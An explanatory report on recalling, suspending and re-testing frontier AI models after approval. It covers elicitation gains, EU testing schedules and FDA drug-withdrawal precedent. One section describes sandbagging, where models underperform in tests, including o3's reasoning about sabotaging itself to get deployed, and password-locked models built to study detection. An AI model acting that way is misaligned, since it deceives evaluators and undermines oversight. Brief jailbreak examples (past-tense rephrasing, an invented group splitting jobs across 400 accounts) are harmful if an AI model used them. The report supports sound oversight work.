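# Recall, suspension and re-evaluation of frontier AI models after approval

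## What does it mean to recall an AI model that was already approved?

In ordinary product safety, a recall means taking back a product, such as a car or a batch of pills, from people who already have it, or making it unusable. In AI, the word has come to cover most of what a government or developer can do about a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time) once people are using it. They can test the model again, restrict what it does or who may use it, suspend it, end its sale, or try to retrieve or disable copies already distributed. If the problem is fixed, they can allow the model back into use.

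Developers have pulled their own models before. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days. Government action against a leading model was mostly theoretical until June 2026, when a US Commerce Department order led Anthropic to disable its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide about two weeks later (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

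Approval means permission from a public authority to deploy a model, given on the evidence available at the time. A new drug needs this kind of permission, but developers of frontier models mostly decide for themselves whether to release them, sometimes after giving government testers early access. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's own decision that a risk is acceptable. What follows therefore covers both a system that people are proposing and powers that governments already use on models that no authority formally approved.

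### The basic terms

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers or a cloud company's, and let customers send requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API). These developers can cut off one customer or all of them. Other developers publish the weights for download. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and modify such an open-weight model, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that nobody can recall it after release.

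Customers usually use an AI model as part of a system, which combines one or more models with a chat window, filters and other software. The difference matters for recalls because several products can use the same model. For example, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, released to the general public with strong safeguards and to a small group of trusted partners with fewer. In principle, an authority could stop one product and leave the other running.

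Safeguards are the measures that stop users from getting dangerous help. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and they put filters around it. A common filter is a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers that look harmful. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours.

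Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do through prompting, tools, fine-tuning (extra training on a particular task) and computing time. A model may fail a test when asked one plain question and pass it, with the same weights, when given good tools and a hundred attempts. The result of a capability test is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and someone who puts in more effort next year may get more out of it.

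### Four acts that share one name

Restriction keeps a model in service but limits who can use it or what they can use it for. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists many ways to do this for models served through an API. A developer can block particular users, or admit only those on a list. It can cap the number of prompts per hour, filter outputs, stop customers from fine-tuning the model, cut its access to the web and other tools, or forbid its use where a failure could do serious harm. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) mentions a request for one such restriction, that OpenAI limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

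Suspension is a temporary stop on supply or use while somebody investigates or fixes a danger. The people who order it expect to revisit the decision.

Withdrawal ends a product's approval or its further supply, so nobody new gets it. People who already have a copy keep it, and a withdrawal alone gives them no reason to stop using it.

Recall reaches those copies as well, by taking them back or disabling them.

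Withdrawing a car or a drug stops further supply, while recalling it retrieves units that customers already have. For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the two are nearly the same, because the developer supplies each answer on request and use ends as soon as supply does. They become separate tasks again once a copy of the weights is held elsewhere, whether by a cloud host, on a corporate customer's servers or on the public internet.

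People in the field use these words loosely. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) has "suspend" in its title, but in the text the company objects to "recalling a commercial model". By the definitions above, the June order led to a suspension. In one of the fictional cases in *Deployment corrections*, the developer carries out a "full market removal" but puts the model back after repairs and tests, so this is also a suspension. The distinction matters because a two-week pause and a permanent ban have very different consequences and require different amounts of evidence. People debating one can badly misunderstand each other if half of them are thinking of the other.

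### The definitions in EU law

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines both recall and withdrawal. Under point 16, a recall is any measure aimed at the return to the provider, "taking out of service" or "disabling the use" of an AI system that the provider has already supplied to deployers. Under point 17, a withdrawal is a measure to keep a system that is still "in the supply chain" from reaching the market. The same distinction applies to cars and pills.

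The definitions of recall and withdrawal both cover an "AI system" and don't mention models. The omission looks odd because the drafters included models elsewhere in the list. "Placing on the market" and "making available on the market" each cover "an AI system or a general-purpose AI model", and point 63 defines general-purpose models. The EU amended the Act in 2026 but left the wording of both definitions in *Article 3* unchanged. *Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall "the model", so the Act applies "withdraw" and "recall" to models without defining either term for them.

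It is hard to judge how much trouble this causes. The obvious reading is to apply the definitions for systems to models too. That works well enough for a model served through an API, since switching off access is "disabling the use". It works less well for a model inside other companies' products. If a developer sells a model to fifty firms and each builds its own system on it, recalling one system stops only that system, while recalling the model stops all fifty, including those in which nobody has found a fault.

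Article 3 defines a deployer as someone who uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal and non-professional activity. Read literally, the definition of recall therefore covers systems supplied to businesses and public bodies but not those supplied only to private users. This may matter little in practice, because a developer that switches off a shared service switches it off for everyone.

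### Why an approval has a date on it

An approval records what particular testers found with the methods, access and time they had. If they found nothing alarming, there may have been nothing to find, or they may have missed it. Bengio and colleagues warn against treating the absence of identified risks as evidence of low risk. Results from red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they run and what tools the model has.

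Tests can miss simple flaws. Researchers got past safety training, for example, by putting a harmful request into the past tense. Tests can also miss behaviour that they were not designed to measure. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The altered models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. An authority that relied on those benchmarks would have had no grounds for treating the altered models differently from the originals.

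Models increasingly behave differently when the setting looks like a test, and experimenters have observed models performing below their real ability in evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging. Nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out, so even a low score from a careful evaluation may understate what a model can do.

The risks of a model can also change after it is approved. O'Brien and colleagues point out that outsiders keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model, such as new tools, software that lets it work through long tasks on its own, and automated searches for better prompts. These improvements can arrive much faster than a new base model, which takes months to build. Developers also ship small updates, which may never go through the tests that the original version did. Changes elsewhere can make a model less safe even if its developer changes nothing. In one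 of the fictional cases in *Deployment corrections*, thieves leak one company's model, and its users build attacks that defeat the safeguards of a rival's model.

Safeguards may become outdated sooner than any other part of an approval. Anthropic wrote in its June statement that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer at present, and that testers will likely find universal jailbreaks eventually. If that is right, an authority that approves a model because of its safeguards is relying on protections that the developer expects to fail in part, and no one can predict when.

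A first approval is still useful, because testing before release catches real problems when they are easier to deal with. Bengio and colleagues note that test scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice, so new evidence might also justify loosening a restriction.

### One invented model, from approval to restoration

The following example illustrates the whole cycle. The model Heron, its developer Calder, the national authority and the numbers are all fictional. The sequence of events draws on the fictional cases of O'Brien and colleagues.

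In January, Calder asks the authority for permission to offer Heron over an API. The authority's testers have six weeks. They give Heron 40 hacking tasks, with a standard set of tools and one hour of computing time for each, and it completes three easy ones. A second team spends 500 hours attacking the safeguards and finds two narrow jailbreaks, which Calder closes. The authority approves Heron and records in its file the versions of the weights and safeguards, the tools and the one-hour limit.

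In June, a university group publishes a free program that lets several copies of Heron share notes and work on one target for two days. With this program, Heron completes 19 of the same 40 tasks, although its weights have not changed. The January testers calculated their results correctly, but their one-hour limit was too short for the ability to appear.

The authority repeats the experiment and gets the same result. The danger seems to arise only in long runs, so the authority chooses to restrict Heron. Calder must cap the length of each run and the number of prompts per hour, and must switch off Heron's tools for everyone except vetted customers. Hospitals that use Heron to draft letters notice no difference. The restriction is meant to stop the dangerous use while disrupting other uses as little as possible.

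Three weeks later, Calder's monitoring team discovers that a criminal group has split one long job across 400 accounts, each under the cap. The group also has a jailbreak that gets past Heron's classifier. Because the restriction depended on the cap, which has failed, the authority suspends Heron, and Calder turns off all access the same evening. The hospitals switch to an older model, as their contracts provide. A small company that built its only product on Heron and arranged no fallback has nothing to sell until the suspension ends.

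Calder trains a new classifier on the attack and adds software that spots accounts working together. Because repeating the January test would prove very little, the authority tests the repaired system with the June program and some attacks of its own. Five weeks after the suspension began, it restores Heron with conditions. The caps stay, customers who want long runs must prove who they are, and the authority will test again in three months. Users find that Heron now refuses some harmless programming requests. Anthropic reported the same side effect from the classifier it added before Fable 5 came back.

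Heron returns to service as a different system built around the same weights, so the authority needs to record both the system and the weights. Had the repairs failed, the authority might have withdrawn the approval, and Heron would have gone off sale permanently. If Calder had also licensed a copy of the weights to a bank that runs Heron on its own machines, neither the suspension nor the withdrawal of the API service would have affected that copy. Getting the bank to delete or disable it would be a recall in the full sense, and would depend on whether the authority had power over the bank and whether the bank had passed the file on.

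### National powers, worldwide products

Heron's authority acts for one country. No international body can approve or recall a frontier model, and existing powers are national or, for the Commission, European. Yet developers routinely offer a model built in one country to users in many others, and Bengio and colleagues note that it may cause harm in a country that had no part in building it. That country's government can restrict access on its own territory, but it needs the cooperation of the developer or the developer's home government to do anything more.

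Five days after the June order, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* described the United States as able and willing to stop a frontier model, but without a clear answer on who should decide to do so or what evidence should trigger that decision.

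## Why and how often should an approved model be tested again?

The invented model Heron became much better at hacking after its approval, although its weights stayed the same. Researchers have measured gains of this kind in real models. A re-test schedule depends mostly on how quickly the gains occur, and researchers know much less about that.

### Better prompts, tools and training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much a finished model can be improved. It sorts the methods it reviews into five types: teaching the model to use tools, changing the prompt, choosing among several candidate answers, fine-tuning on better data, and scaffolding. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that passes it information, runs its tools and organises its work into steps.

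Other researchers had tried these methods on different benchmarks, which made the results hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted them into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain. The gain is C′/C, where C is the amount of computing used to train a model that reaches a certain score with the help of an enhancement, and C′ is the estimated amount needed to train a model that reaches the same score without help.

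Toolformer's makers, for example, fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. This took about 0.1% of the computing used in its original training. The model then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing, so the gain from fine-tuning was equivalent to multiplying the training computing by more than 20. Most of the methods in the review had a gain above 5. Asking a model to think step by step had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks and needed no training, though each answer took about ten times as much computing.

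These methods are also cheap. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. GPT-4's training used an estimated $50 million of computing, 0.01% of which is $5,000. Many people could therefore afford to improve a frontier model even though they could never build one.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and have little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains are limited to particular tasks; a calculator, for example, helps with little besides arithmetic. Developers now build tool use and step-by-step reasoning into their models before release, so the techniques from 2023 would probably add less today.

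In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how much a hacker could improve a model on a tiny budget. They gave an open-weight coding model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, puzzles that require breaking into a program to find hidden text. The puzzles came from a competition for high school students, and the team used 54 for practice and 36 for the test.

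The imaginary hacker could let the model try each puzzle several times, or give it more steps per try. The model could also rewrite its prompt after a failure, train on its successful solutions to the practice puzzles, or redesign its scaffold. The hacker could not use outside knowledge or a stronger model. Eight hours of computing on one H100, a chip common in data centres, raised the score by more than 40% relative to the starting point. For example, a model that had solved 10 of the 36 puzzles would solve at least 14.

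This kind of improvement works well for hacking because an attacker can usually see at once whether an attempt worked, then train the model on the successes. Wei and colleagues point out that it works less well against a target that reacts. For example, a login page may lock after a few wrong passwords, while a thief with a stolen file can keep trying to crack it. Their test was also small and easy, and covered only one model, well below the frontier, so it is better evidence that such gains are cheap than that they are large for today's leading models.

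OpenAI tried something similar on purpose with its open-weight model gpt-oss, fine-tuning it to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. The resulting paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), concludes that releasing the model added little risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. OpenAI's researchers also warn that even this deliberate attempt may have fallen short of the model's maximum ability, and that most of their tests used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

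A new model from one company can also improve an old model from another. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers had stronger models write scaffolds for weaker ones, without changing any weights. GPT-5.4-mini gained more than Gemini-3.5-flash, which started out better. The scaffolds improved as the stronger model used more reasoning effort. The tests were puzzles about what characters in a story believe and want. On one test, the best scaffolds worked by turning regularities in the puzzles into rules. This approach may not carry over to messier tasks, and the weaker models still failed many of the hardest puzzles.

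New connections matter because they let a model use its existing knowledge to take actions. Davidson and colleagues mention a project that linked a language model to robotic equipment for making chemicals. New jailbreaks add no ability, but they give more people access to the abilities a model already has. A capability test with the safeguards switched off won't detect a new jailbreak, so a proper re-test needs to both measure what the model can do and attack its safeguards.

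### More computing time for each task

The best recent evidence on computing time comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The models could revise and resubmit their answers, and in half the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was right.

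| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

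The gains on the two software benchmarks were small because testers already use large budgets there. The HealthBench result is more surprising, since raising its tiny usual budget hardly helped. More computing therefore does not always increase ability. The gain on FrontierMath was also measured on only 12 problems and varied a lot between models.

Extra computing also helped more when models got feedback, raising scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 15.5 points when models learned whether they were right and by 8.3 points when they didn't. These scores credit a model with its best answer, and success rates fell on most benchmarks when McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last one. A user who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one will therefore get less out of the extra computing. Hackers often can tell, so hacking is one of the areas where an authority should worry most about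 a short test.

AISI's hacking tests support the same conclusion. McFadyen and colleagues checked whether scores were still rising when the token budget ran out. They divided the points gained over the last doubling of the budget by 0.30, the base-10 logarithm of 2, to get the slope, which is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. If a score went from 40% at 25 million tokens to 43% at 50 million, the slope would be 10 points. They treat a slope under 1 point as weak growth. All ten models in the main set of hacking tasks were above that line at 50 million tokens, so the tests had not yet reached the models' limits.

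Newer models generally scored higher with large token budgets, mostly because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. Testing with a fixed budget may therefore understate each generation's capabilities by more than the last. An authority that kept the token limit from its first approval for consistency could measure capabilities less accurately every year.

Testers sometimes accept an understated score because they want to compare models. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it estimates their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AISI acknowledges that the cap and its simple scaffold make the models look weaker than they are, but without the cap they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The cap is reasonable for tracking progress, but an authority deciding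 whether a model is safe needs a score that doesn't understate what the model can do.

Specialised scaffolds don't always help either. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, a research group that measures how well AI handles long tasks, compared its default scaffolds with the specialised coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI offer. Neither product beat the defaults, at least for the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied results from a public leaderboard and found that the choice of scaffold sometimes matters nearly as much as the choice of model. These findings are compatible because some scaffolds are much worse than others, but once testers have a good one, switching to another may add little.

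### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

On one day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 test with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions.

With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for its models, which also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. The Provider Adapter harness gave the better result and cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

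Reasoning effort doesn't explain the gap between the two headline scores, although they come from different settings. At the "max" setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. At "high", it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. With reasoning effort set to none, it still scored 96.7% with the adapter.

If an authority had tested Astra with only the Standard harness, it would have recorded a score 36 to 45 points lower than the same model reached at the same setting with other software that already existed. Both results date from the same day, so they don't measure how fast a model improves after release. They come from one model playing games with fixed rules, and a gap of that size may not appear on a test of hacking or biology.

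They also show how easily people can misread a re-test. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness. If an authority re-tests a model with a better harness and the score jumps, it should also re-run the old harness so that it can tell whether the model or the test changed.

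### Models that behave differently under test

A low score can also result from sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability in a test. Bengio and colleagues report that in some experiments, models did this after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. During one evaluation, the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 included the line "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?"

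Researchers set up these situations on purpose, so the results show that the behaviour is possible but give little evidence of how often it spoils a real test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) suggests that basic monitoring would probably catch current models doing this. The paper also raises the possibility that someone could train a model to fail a safety test on purpose. To study detection, one team built models that perform badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contains a password. A second team then tried to judge which of five models were underperforming, and on which tests.

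Repeating the same test does not help here, because the model may behave the same way, so the second test has to be different. Testers can disguise the setting, fine-tune the model on similar tasks, or read its reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test. They can also compare its results with records of real use. If customers regularly use the model for work that it failed to do in the test, the test was flawed.

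### The schedules that exist

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to meet the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models. Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the code sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. If the model is among the developer's most capable on the market, the developer must send an updated report at least every six months, much as drug companies file periodic safety reports on medicines already on sale. Each update is based on a full risk assessment, though the developer can reuse earlier work that still holds.

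The developer can skip the six-month update in three cases: if it will release a more capable model within a month, if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already passed, or if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have not changed since the last report. Affordances include access to tools and computing power.

Under that last exception, a developer might argue that a model with the same weights has the same capabilities, even after outsiders have found much better ways to use it. But another part of the code requires an update whenever the developer has reason to think that its case for the model no longer holds, and the examples given include better evaluation methods and more computing power at the time of use. The sensible reading is that a developer has to check whether capabilities have changed before claiming that they haven't,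 but the code doesn't say so directly.

Between full assessments, developers also run lighter tests, which can be automated. Each developer chooses when to run them, for example after a certain time or when more people get access.

Developers' own safety frameworks can be vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% for how it accounts for improvements made to a model after training. That developer promises to test its model with the tools and scaffolds that an attacker might use "in the current ecosystem". The reviewers wanted more detail, especially on reasoning models, which people can often improve by giving them more computing power. Because the available tools change, the developer also needs to set a date for checking which new ones have come into use.

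METR came closer to giving such a date in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It used an aggressive extrapolation over the next six months and judged that further development would pose low risk if trends held, but said it couldn't rule out a sudden break. That judgement needs review after six months.

Auditing a company is separate from testing its model. An auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own rules. A company can therefore pass an audit even though a tool published by somebody else has made its model dangerous, or fail one because of poor records about a harmless model. Illinois's SB 315 relies on annual audits and the draft Great American AI Act on audits twice a year, but an audit interval doesn't by itself determine how often anyone tests a model. The EU code treats the two separately. Under the code, developers are expected to review at least once a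 year whether their safety framework is good enough and whether they have followed it, in addition to producing the six-month Model Report.

### Incident deadlines and unscheduled tests

The EU code sets much shorter deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The clock starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The first report is due within:

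- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

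These deadlines are for reporting incidents to the AI Office. A serious incident is also a reason to update the Model Report, but the code's only time limit for the update is "within a reasonable amount of time". A developer could therefore have to report within two days that its model helped shut down a power grid, but have no fixed deadline for finding out whether the model could do it again.

An authority could close that gap by naming in advance the events that lead to an unscheduled test. The EU code already requires developers to list the conditions under which their safety case would no longer hold. Some of the events below come from the code's grounds for an update, and the others follow from the evidence above.

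- The developer retrains the model, gives it new tools or lets it run for longer. The EU code requires the assessment to be finished before such a change reaches users.
- Someone publishes a scaffold, prompt or training method that clearly raises scores on a dangerous task.
- A new jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.
- Customers connect the model to something that raises the stakes, such as laboratory equipment or a power grid.
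- A much stronger model comes out, which people could use to build scaffolds for the older one.
- The model, or a similar one, causes a serious incident or nearly does.
- Testers find a fault in the original test, or signs that the model behaved differently because it was a test.
- Someone steals or leaks the weights, so that outsiders can fine-tune the model and remove its safeguards.

If every item on this list led to a full assessment, testers could not keep up, because new scaffolds appear all the time. Many add nothing, so a quick automatic run on a fixed set of tasks can first show whether a new method makes a real difference, and a full test can follow if it does. Deciding whether a bad result justifies suspending the model is a separate step that needs its own evidence.

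### Working out an interval

For scheduled tests, a simple formula gives a starting point:

*time to next test = (margin below the danger threshold − allowance for measurement error) / rate of elicitation gain*

Suppose an authority decides that a model becomes dangerous once it can do hacking jobs that take a skilled person eight hours. In the first test, the model manages two-hour jobs, which is two doublings below that threshold. The authority thinks the test may have understated the model's ability by one doubling, which leaves a margin of one doubling. If better prompts, tools and scaffolds add one doubling a year, the next test is due in 12 months. If they add two a year, it is due in 6 months. All of these numbers are hypothetical.

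The EU code calls for a safety margin that covers both under-elicitation in tests and improvements made after testing, but developers set its size. Davidson and colleagues proposed a similar "safety buffer" in 2023, with protective measures starting below the level of ability known to be dangerous.

The allowance for error can matter as much as the rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which gave models 2 million tokens per task and found that the best could do hacking tasks that take an expert about three hours. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a web summary of the findings, adds that the horizon of one of those models, GPT-5.3 Codex, rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, or about 1.8 doublings, when the researchers re-ran its failed tasks with 10 million tokens. This figure needs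 some caution because it comes second-hand and re-running only the failures can only raise it. But if the authority in the example used an allowance of 1.8 doublings, it would have to test again after about ten weeks at the slower rate and five at the faster one.

The rate is harder to estimate. The same study found that the hacking ability of AI has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, or about twice a year, but this figure should not be used directly in the formula because it compares each new model with earlier ones. Much of the improvement may come from new training, which a model with fixed weights never gets. Measuring the right rate would require keeping one model unchanged and testing it every few months with the best methods available at the time. McFadyen and colleagues kept their models fixed, but they varied the amount of computing and held the methods constant, so their results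 measure the effect of more computing without the effect of a year of new ideas.

The formula also assumes that gains arrive steadily, but a new harness can deliver its whole gain in a day, so a schedule needs the list of triggering events beside it. The authority also has to leave time for the test itself. If testing takes six weeks and the interval is six months, the work should begin after about four and a half months. If the allowance is as large as the margin, the interval is zero and the authority has no grounds for waiting. It should either run a better test or treat the model as though it had already crossed the threshold.

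Testers who use large token budgets and several good scaffolds before approval can justify a smaller allowance and wait longer before the next test. They can also check whether the score is still rising when the tokens run out. If it is, the allowance should be larger than if the score had levelled off.

### Which old models are worth testing

The computing for a re-test can be cheap. AISI puts the average cost of one attempt at a hacking task, with a limit of 50 million tokens, at about $10, and the highest at under $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its set would cost about $3,550, and testing 300 models twice a year would cost about $2.1 million. This estimate covers only hacking, with one scaffold, and excludes the wages of the people who design the tests, attack the safeguards and read the results.

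Regulators are likely to run out of skilled people before they run out of money. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter expect hundreds of models to pass the AI Act's computing threshold within a few years. They want the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. To test 300 models twice a year, a unit of that size would have to run six tests per person each year, on top of its other work.

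One solution is to test only the most capable models. The drafters assumed the chapter's rules would cover about 5 to 15 companies, and they want the Commission to raise the threshold or find another way to limit the rules to risks specific to the frontier. The six-month updates already apply only to each developer's most capable models. There is a good case for this, because an older, weaker model adds little danger if a criminal can already use the newest one. The newest models also tend to get the most out of large computing budgets.

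A model should stay on the testing schedule after its developer releases a better one, because a criminal will choose whichever model is easiest to misuse. The new model may have strong safeguards and careful monitoring, while last year's model has older filters that people have already learned to get around. The results of *AI4AI at Test-Time* also suggest that a good scaffold can help a weaker model more than a stronger one.

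A workable compromise would be to run quick, inexpensive automatic tests on every model still in service and keep full assessments for the most capable models and any older model that has come close to a danger threshold. To avoid full testing of an old model, a developer could bring its safeguards up to the new model's standard or stop offering it.

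## How do drug regulators withdraw an approval?

Drug regulators have much more experience than AI testers in dealing with problems discovered after a product is approved. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug can go on sale, and federal law sets out how the government can reverse that decision. The full procedure can take years, and most companies take a dangerous drug off the market before the government has to complete the process.

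### The legal grounds

Section 505(e) of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) lists five findings that oblige the government to withdraw an approval:

- Experience or tests show that the drug is unsafe under the approved conditions of use.
- New clinical experience or new kinds of test, weighed together with the original evidence, leave the drug's safety unproven.
- New information leaves no substantial evidence that the drug does what its label claims.
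- The company ignored a written notice to file patent information.
- The application contained an untrue statement of a material fact.

A second list covers faults that allow, but don't require, the government to withdraw an approval, such as poor record-keeping or a misleading label that the company fails to correct. FDA's own rule, *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, adds other faults, including leaving a study out of the application without explaining why.

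The second finding is the most useful for thinking about AI. The government only has to prove that the drug is no longer shown to be safe, not that it is dangerous, and the Act accepts "tests by new methods" as evidence. With a power like this, the authority in the Heron example could act on the new test result before anyone used the model in an attack.

Before withdrawing an approval on any of these grounds, the government must notify the company and offer it a hearing.

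### Suspension without a hearing

The Act has one exception for emergencies. If the Secretary of Health and Human Services finds an "imminent hazard to the public health", the Secretary can suspend an approval immediately and offer an expedited hearing afterwards. The Secretary must make this decision personally and can't delegate it to FDA.

Joseph Califano, who held the equivalent post in 1977, was the first to use this power. He used it against phenformin, a drug that lowered blood sugar in adults with diabetes. It sometimes caused lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half the people who developed it. In October 1976, FDA's expert advisers unanimously recommended taking phenformin off the market. A consumer organisation petitioned for an emergency suspension the following April, FDA began the ordinary procedure in May, and Califano suspended the approval on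 25 July.

Seven doctors and six patients sued to keep phenformin available. The judge's opinion in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977) sets out the calculation behind the suspension. FDA staff estimated that the drug caused between 0.25 and 4 cases of lactic acidosis a year for every 1,000 users, and therefore between 0.125 and 2 deaths. About 385,000 Americans were taking it, so the estimate came to roughly 4 to 60 deaths a month. Even the lowest estimate implied nearly 50 deaths if the ordinary procedure took another year.

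Califano also considered what would happen to patients who lost the drug suddenly, whether the ordinary procedure would probably end in withdrawal anyway, and whether anything else could protect the public. The manufacturers had changed the label in January, but he concluded that this wouldn't reduce use quickly enough.

The doctors and patients argued that there could be no emergency when much of the data was old. The district court disagreed and refused to block the suspension. It reasoned that a hazard can be imminent without being a sudden crisis, as long as serious harm is substantially likely before the ordinary procedure can finish. FDA had also worked out the size of the risk only that spring, after re-analysing the old data. The judge didn't decide which scientists were right, because he only had to ask whether Califano had a rational basis for acting.

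Califano gave doctors 90 days to move most patients from phenformin to other treatments, and arranged for the few for whom its benefits outweighed its risks to keep getting it. The formal withdrawal came in November 1978, nearly 16 months after the suspension. Officials had expected it to take six to twelve months.

A later Secretary, Margaret Heckler, refused a similar petition against two anti-inflammatory drugs. Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler* reports that she chose stronger labels that would restrict the drugs to patients with no better option.

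### Why companies usually give in

Under FDA's rule, the agency can tell a company that a problem is serious enough to take the drug off the market, and ask it to waive its right to a hearing. If the company agrees, FDA withdraws the approval and publishes a short summary of both sides' views. Companies rarely refuse, according to Medical Xpress (2022), but when they do, FDA must go through a "long, onerous process."

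A company that agrees to withdraw a drug avoids a public fight over its evidence. The drug may also be worth little by then, because doctors stop prescribing drugs they think are dangerous and injured patients can sue. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) adds that drug companies make more money from new products than from old ones, partly because of patents. They therefore need the regulator's goodwill for the next approval, and could lose more by fighting over an old drug than the drug is worth.

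AI developers depend on new products even more than drug companies do, since they replace their leading models within months. If they needed an authority's permission for each new model, that authority could probably get them to withdraw old ones without a formal order. Without that control over the next release, developers have much less reason to comply with a request to withdraw a model.

### How regulators notice a danger

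Trials before approval are too small and too short to catch every danger. According to KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety Actions*, most of the main trials behind drug approvals had fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less. At the death rates the FDA estimated for phenformin, the expected number of deaths in a six-month trial of 1,000 people would be between 0.06 and 1. Researchers could easily see no deaths, or see one and attribute it to chance.

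Regulators keep collecting evidence after they approve a drug, a practice called pharmacovigilance. The simplest form of evidence is the spontaneous report, in which a doctor, patient or company tells the regulator about a suspected side effect. These reports can reveal a rare and distinctive illness after only a few cases. They are much worse at revealing an increase in a common illness, because a doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has no particular reason to suspect a painkiller. Many people never report side effects, and the reports alone don't show how many others took the drug safely.

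Companies must also report new safety information to regulators. In the United States, they report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days, and send broader safety reports every three months for the first three years after approval, then once a year. In the EU, the broader reports are usually due every six months for a drug's first two years on sale, every year for the next two, and every three years after that.

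These schedules slow down because experience with a drug accumulates while the drug stays the same. That reasoning doesn't apply to AI models, because people may find new ways to improve a model years after its release.

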